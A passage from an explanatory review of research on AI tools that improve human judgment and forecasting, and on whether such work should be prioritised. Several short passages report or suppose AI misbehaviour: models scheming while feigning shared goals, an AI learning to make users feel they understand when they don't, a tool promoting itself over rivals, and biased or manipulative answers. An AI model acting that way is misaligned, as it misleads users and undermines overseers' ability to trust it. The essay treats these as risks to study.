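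There is no clear sign of this harm in a real forecasting crowd, but the only test is weak. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did not move detectably toward the AI models' forecasts after Spiro accounted for the general movement toward the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also used the first forecasts recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people could have been relying on chatbots for long.

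Groups can keep their views varied by having people form their own before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent human and AI judgments over giving people AI advice. There is similar evidence from creative writing. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that when people wrote metaphors, the group's ideas became more alike if AI supplied them, but stayed nearly as varied if people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording. Fügener and colleagues suggest giving each person different advice, which worked well in their tests for both individuals and simulated crowds.

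## Should AI that improves judgment be given priority?

Some researchers argue that AI for improving judgment should advance faster than other AI, so that people have good advice before they face the hardest decisions about the technology. They often call this field "AI for epistemics", meaning tools that help people find out what is true and reason well.

The case for giving this work some priority is reasonable, but it depends on predictions that are hard to test. The evidence for testing these tools and helping decision-makers use them is stronger than the evidence for training AI to be better at philosophy.

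### The argument from timing

Differential progress means speeding up some technologies relative to others because of their effect on risk. Suppose a city will be able to hand control of its flood gates to an AI system in 24 months, but an AI that can advise the mayor on whether this is safe will arrive in 27 months, three months too late. If extra effort brings the adviser forward by six months, it will arrive three months before the decision. Speeding up both technologies by six months would still leave the adviser three months late.

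Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, apply this reasoning to existential risks, such as human extinction. When AI is improving quickly, they argue, even a small speed-up could change which of two capabilities comes first. Applied to judgment, the argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will force people to make high-stakes decisions.
2. Better judgment would improve those decisions.
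3. By default, the tools will arrive too late, or people will adopt them too late.
4. Extra effort now can change that.

Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, forecasts that AI will force people to decide how to manage AI systems with harmful goals and whether to grant AI systems rights. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress so far, which is some reason to expect these decisions early.

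In experiments, people usually do better with AI help, but the doctors who used GPT-4 in 2024 and the members of the public in the Oxford trial gained little or nothing. None of these experiments involved a decision like whether to release a dangerous AI system.

The evidence on timing is mixed. AI forecasting caught up with superforecasters sooner than most experts expected, and companies already sell it. AI is further behind in philosophical reasoning, and good tools can go unused for years, as prediction markets have in US intelligence agencies.

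The clearest sign that extra effort can make a tool available sooner comes from Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament. The best scaffolds improved forecasts about as much as nine months of model progress would. A gain of nine months would be more than enough to give the mayor advice in time. But this is only one tournament, and forecasting is unusually easy to score.

### Tools for checking claims and planning ahead

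Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools that would help people decide what to trust.

| Tool | How it would work | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | AI adds context to misleading claims anywhere online | Persuading websites and readers to adopt it |
| Rhetoric highlighting | AI compares a text with its sources and marks misleading sentences | The cost of checking every sentence |
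| Reliability tracking | AI scores a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises | Vague claims, and people who delete their mistakes |
| Epistemic virtue tests | Researchers swap the names or opinions in a question to see whether a model favours its developer or flatters the user | Developers may train models to pass the test |
| Provenance tracing | AI follows a claim back to the original evidence | Working out sources that a text doesn't cite |

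The idea for the notes comes from the social network X, where users can propose a note correcting a post. X displays the note only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots have started to write such notes, though people must still approve them. Forethought's version would also have AI predict which notes readers will approve, so that a correction could appear before a false claim spreads.

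Cost affects which of these tools are practical. Forethought estimates that writing a note for a post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands read it. Highlighting rhetoric for a single reader is much more expensive. In an hour, a person might read 30 pages of 20 sentences each. Five calls to a model per sentence, at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, would use 3 million tokens. That would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Checking a widely read article once therefore makes more sense than checking everything one person reads.

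Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) covers tools for understanding events and planning ahead. One would give anyone a forecast as easily as a search engine gives results. Another would automate scenario planning:

1. The mayor describes a situation and a possible action, such as closing a bridge during a flood.
2. AI models play the people and organisations involved.
3. Another model acts as a "game master" and decides what their choices lead to.
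4. The system runs the scenario hundreds of times and reports what made the biggest difference.

Many runs don't guarantee accuracy, because a bias in the game master would affect all of them. Researchers also can't easily tell whether a scenario about 2030 is informative until 2030. They could test the method on past events, but the scenarios might still be coherent stories that misrepresent how the world works.

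A third tool would automate open-source intelligence, which is analysis based on public information. Given a news story, it would list possible motives for each party's actions, with the evidence for each motive. Such analysis is most valuable when people are hiding something, but the tool would give them more reason to hide it. Forethought thinks it would still do more good than harm, but isn't confident.

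### Raising the floor or the ceiling

Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on a talk by the company's chief executive, divides these projects into those that raise the floor, by making everyone reason better, and those that raise the ceiling, by helping people understand things better than anyone does now. During a flood, the first kind might help residents recognise a false rumour that a dam has burst, while the second might give the mayor a better analysis than any expert could produce.

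Elicit, which makes a research tool, hopes to improve on today's best judgment by using AI for analysis that people don't have the patience to do. A think tank that studies a country's future might consider a few dozen social, technological and economic factors. An AI could examine thousands and look for evidence on each. Elicit's chief executive imagines an eventual equivalent of AlphaZero, the game-playing AI, that searches a huge tree of possible events and responses.

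The better investment depends on who makes the important decisions. If a few officials and company leaders will decide how to use advanced AI, a tool for them could matter more than one for millions of readers. But if voters' beliefs constrain those leaders, raising the public's minimum level of judgment may matter just as much. Forethought leaves this question open.

### Choosing work that lasts

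A tool that is useful today may be obsolete when the next model arrives. To avoid this, Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) recommends against working on problems that more computing power will solve anyway, or that companies already have strong reasons to work on, such as making AI agents more reliable. It also favours projects that show governments and AI companies what the technology can do, because they will have the best access to powerful models.

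Several of his suggested projects would produce better evidence about forecasting. One is to have AI write forecasting questions and check the answers, which would provide plenty of training and test material. ForecastBench now does some of this with question templates.

Another project is to train models only on text from before a certain date. Researchers could then ask such a model to forecast events after that date, and learn which methods work for long-range forecasts without waiting years. This requires planning, because a developer has to sort the training data by date before an expensive training run begins. Dating the data is also difficult, as the leaks in backtests show.

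Finnveden also wants experiments on which kinds of AI advice lead people towards the truth. These are more urgent than tests of AI alone, because researchers can keep an old model that doesn't know about recent events, but they can't make people forget those events. He suggests running the experiments on forecasts of events 1 to 12 months away. Some researchers would try to make the AI as helpful as possible, while others would try to make it subtly misleading. If people couldn't spot the misleading advice, they would have good reason to distrust AI advice about the more distant future too.

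This last proposal fits the evidence on assisted judgment particularly well. AI systems often outperform the people they help, so better models alone may not improve people's decisions. The proposal would also test whether people can resist bad advice. Shaw and Nave found that people often fail to do this, even on simple puzzles.

### When AI can build the tools itself

AI increasingly does research and writes software, so tools for better judgment may soon be easy to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that this will change the field's main obstacle. Two years ago it was the quality of the models, and now it is often a lack of work on building good tools. Once AI can do that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to make a strong tool quickly. The hard part will be making sure that the tool is accurate and that people trust it only if it is.

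Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The automated researchers read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, aiming for better scores on public safety benchmarks. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

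This is encouraging for AI advice, since sycophancy makes advice worse. But the automated researchers succeeded on problems where a benchmark could show whether a change had worked. If AI can raise almost any score, the choice of score becomes crucial. For example, a developer might train an AI to explain difficult concepts by rewarding explanations that users find helpful. The AI might learn to make users feel that they understand even when they don't, and the users and the developer might not notice.

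Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for cases where a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. For example, people might give rights and resources to AI systems that aren't conscious, or deny them to systems that are. Wei Dai has written about similar dangers and stressed the importance of metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works. Using a second AI to check the first isn't enough, because someone then has to check the second.

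People may also come to rely on a mediocre tool and never switch, a danger Forethought calls trust lock-in. The tool might recommend itself and criticise its rivals, and people who get their information from it would have trouble discovering its faults. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, so that people can use records of how the tools work to settle disputes about which deserve trust. Organisations with good motives but little money could test richer companies' tools instead of building their own.

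Forethought also proposes collecting examples of wise decisions now, since more AI labour won't necessarily speed up work that depends on people. This might help, but as with the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a model trained on these examples would learn the judgment of the people who chose them, including their mistakes.

These problems are worse for some tools than for others. Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so people can judge a forecasting system by its record. A tool that decides which news stories are misleading could more easily become entrenched. The danger of undetected error is greatest in philosophical and other conceptual research, where a convincing argument may be the only evidence that an answer is right.

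### Should developers train AI to be better at philosophy?

Despite that danger, some researchers want developers to improve conceptual reasoning selectively. Cooper and colleagues argue that once AI can reduce AI risks as well as human experts can, it may do vastly more than people could unaided, so it matters a great deal whether AI reaches that level before it gains dangerous capabilities. Much of the work of reducing these risks, such as planning how to govern AI, is conceptual. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, similarly argues that making AI safe may require a lot of research that experiments and formal methods can't easily check.

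The Conceptual Reasoning Index is meant as a first step. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped create it, also works on improving conceptual reasoning, much of the time with Anthropic, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme (MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*).

An essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy shows how unsettled the basic ideas are. The runner-up, AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, treats philosophy as the work of dividing reality into fields that people can study separately, so that a physicist doesn't need to know psychology. One judge, an academic philosopher, thought this captured only a narrow part of philosophy. Another prize-winning entry compared several ways to train a wise AI, such as having it imitate wise people or working out what wisdom is and building an AI on those principles. A developer who chose the wrong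 definition could make rapid progress on a skill other than the one intended.

*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that such training would itself be dangerous. It argues that current models already have somewhat bad goals, and that weak conceptual reasoning helps keep them from scheming (pretending to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others). Training could remove this weakness before people have had much help from AI on narrower safety tasks.

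Supporters accept that this risk matters more than any general speed-up in AI progress. But according to a passage that williawa quotes, they expect better conceptual reasoning "to accelerate AI safety more than it accelerates scheming". Neither side's forecast follows from the benchmark scores. A model that is better at finding flaws in an argument might find flaws in a safety plan, or in its own reasons for obeying people. Developers could train smaller models this way first and measure both effects before training a powerful one.

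### Would this speed up dangerous AI?

Better judgment could also speed up AI progress in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that this depends on the tool. A negotiation assistant does little to help anyone build more powerful AI. It might attract investment to the industry, but it might also draw skilled people away from more dangerous work. A tool that automates research is riskier because the same methods could speed up AI research. For such tools, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having them sooner against having less time to prepare for powerful AI.

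This comparison is especially difficult for subjects with little data. Current AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, and there are few reliable examples of good long-term strategy. If the only solution were to make AI learn from as few examples as people do, the same advance would probably make it better at almost everything. An attempt to improve judgment could then cause the rapid progress it was meant to prepare people for.

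Developers may be able to avoid this by collecting better examples for the subjects they care about, or by building scaffolds that get better results from existing models. Forecasting scaffolds show that the second approach can work when there are outcomes to check. It isn't clear how well either approach would work in philosophy.

Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, recommends that developers first build an adviser about twice as good as the best human thinkers, then ask it whether to continue. According to *preliminary notes on llm forecasting and epistemics*, builders should likewise use their own tools to judge whether further improvements would do more good than harm. This is sensible if the tool has a good record on similar questions. But its advice about its own successors would be among the hardest to check, and a company that expects to profit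 could ignore it.

### Will general progress deliver the tools anyway?

If better models will bring good judgment on their own, special effort is unnecessary. In 2025 tests, Cooper and colleagues found that models' scores for judging arguments matched their general capabilities well, which supports this view. Companies also have commercial reasons to build useful tools, so a charity that pays for one may only displace work a company would have done anyway.

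Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that nobody is likely to bring an important tool forward by decades. They think a few weeks or months is realistic for the most profitable tools, and perhaps years for those that companies neglect. They suggest four ways to do it:

- collect training data and create tests for the skill
- build scaffolds around existing models
- persuade companies or governments to devote computing power to the tool
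- remove obstacles to its use, such as a poor interface or a lack of trust

Even a short-lived advantage could be valuable if it came at the right time. A scaffold that puts the mayor's adviser nine months ahead is useful if the decision falls within those nine months, even if a later model makes the scaffold obsolete. But nobody knows when the crucial decisions will come. Forethought's *Project ideas* makes a similar point about waiting for AI to solve the problems it creates, since AI may be able to cause those problems before it can analyse them.

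There may also be too little commercial demand for accuracy. Gooen argues that the most popular public thinkers are often better at marketing than at research, and that accurate forecasting is still a niche interest. If so, companies may not build the best tools by default. But decision-makers might also ignore the tools if a charity paid for them, so better tools might change very little unless demand also grew.

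### Who would benefit?

AI that can model people well enough to inform them can also be used to manipulate them. Forethought warns that governments or companies could use AI to produce personalised propaganda, discredit reliable sources or monitor what people say. An AI could also become biased without anyone intending it. For example, a company might train it to increase profits and not notice that it has learned to give misleading answers about the company's products.

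Honest forecasting tools could concentrate power too. If forecasts keep improving as people spend more on them, the richest organisations will have the best forecasts and could use them to become even richer. Forethought thinks such tools are most likely to help if many people have them. That would prevent a monopoly on good forecasts, but it would also give them to people who want to do harm. Forethought's best guess is that the overall effect would be good, though it calls this a judgment call.

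Finnveden suggests more specific protections. Independent testers could check whether an AI tells different audiences contradictory things, and whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking to it. Laws could forbid companies from paying for favourable treatment by another company's AI. Finnveden also wants AI to become better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. One test suggested that models already were when he wrote in 2024, but it would take continued testing to show whether this stays true as they improve.

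### Do bad decisions come from bad judgment?

Better advice helps only if ignorance or poor reasoning is the problem. Gooen thinks bad decisions by important people often come from conflicts of interest or stubborn ideology, and that someone has usually recommended the right choice already. He also thinks strategy is a small part of success in many organisations. In his illustration, improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might add only 0.5% to its profits.

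Finnveden expects a much larger effect on the greatest risks. He argues that hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, so a takeover would probably result from an "unforced error" by people who underestimated the danger. He would cut his estimate of the probability of a takeover by more than half if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is a personal judgment, and it assumes that informed people would act on what they knew. A company might still take a large risk if it believed that a competitor would otherwise take it first.

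But better information can sometimes make selfish decisions harder. If residents can see that the mayor's forecast of flood damage is far below every independent estimate, the mayor may struggle to defend a cheap wall. People may also accept a fair method before they know whose side it will favour. For instance, before anyone knows whether an AI system's forecasts will support building the wall, a council could agree to publish them for a year. Neither approach would change the council's aims, but both would make it harder to claim ignorance.

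### Funding and adoption so far

Some funders and companies already support this work. Finnveden reports that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting. The Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the 2025 paper, and Elicit credits the foundation with a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. The essay competition received 90 entries and awarded $25,000 in prizes. These examples don't show total funding, but Forethought suggests that AI companies, governments and large charities may not yet see such tools as a priority.

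In 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt called for a much larger effort, suggesting that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful AI applications, and that the share could later exceed half. These applications include tools for negotiation and safety research as well as judgment. The figure is a rough opinion, and they didn't calculate how much risk the extra people would remove.

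There are also early signs of adoption. X has published AI-written notes, and people use Elicit's research tool, mostly for questions in biomedicine and pharmaceuticals. An approved note shows that readers found it useful, and a large number of users shows that a product meets a need, but neither shows that anyone made a better decision.

Forethought expects organisations to be the main users of forecasting and planning tools at first. Someone there has to risk their reputation by recommending the tool, even if the benefits go mostly to others. A government could test whether such tools help by adding AI forecasts to a random selection of its regular briefings, then recording whether officials read the forecasts, whether the forecasts changed their decisions, and how those decisions turned out.
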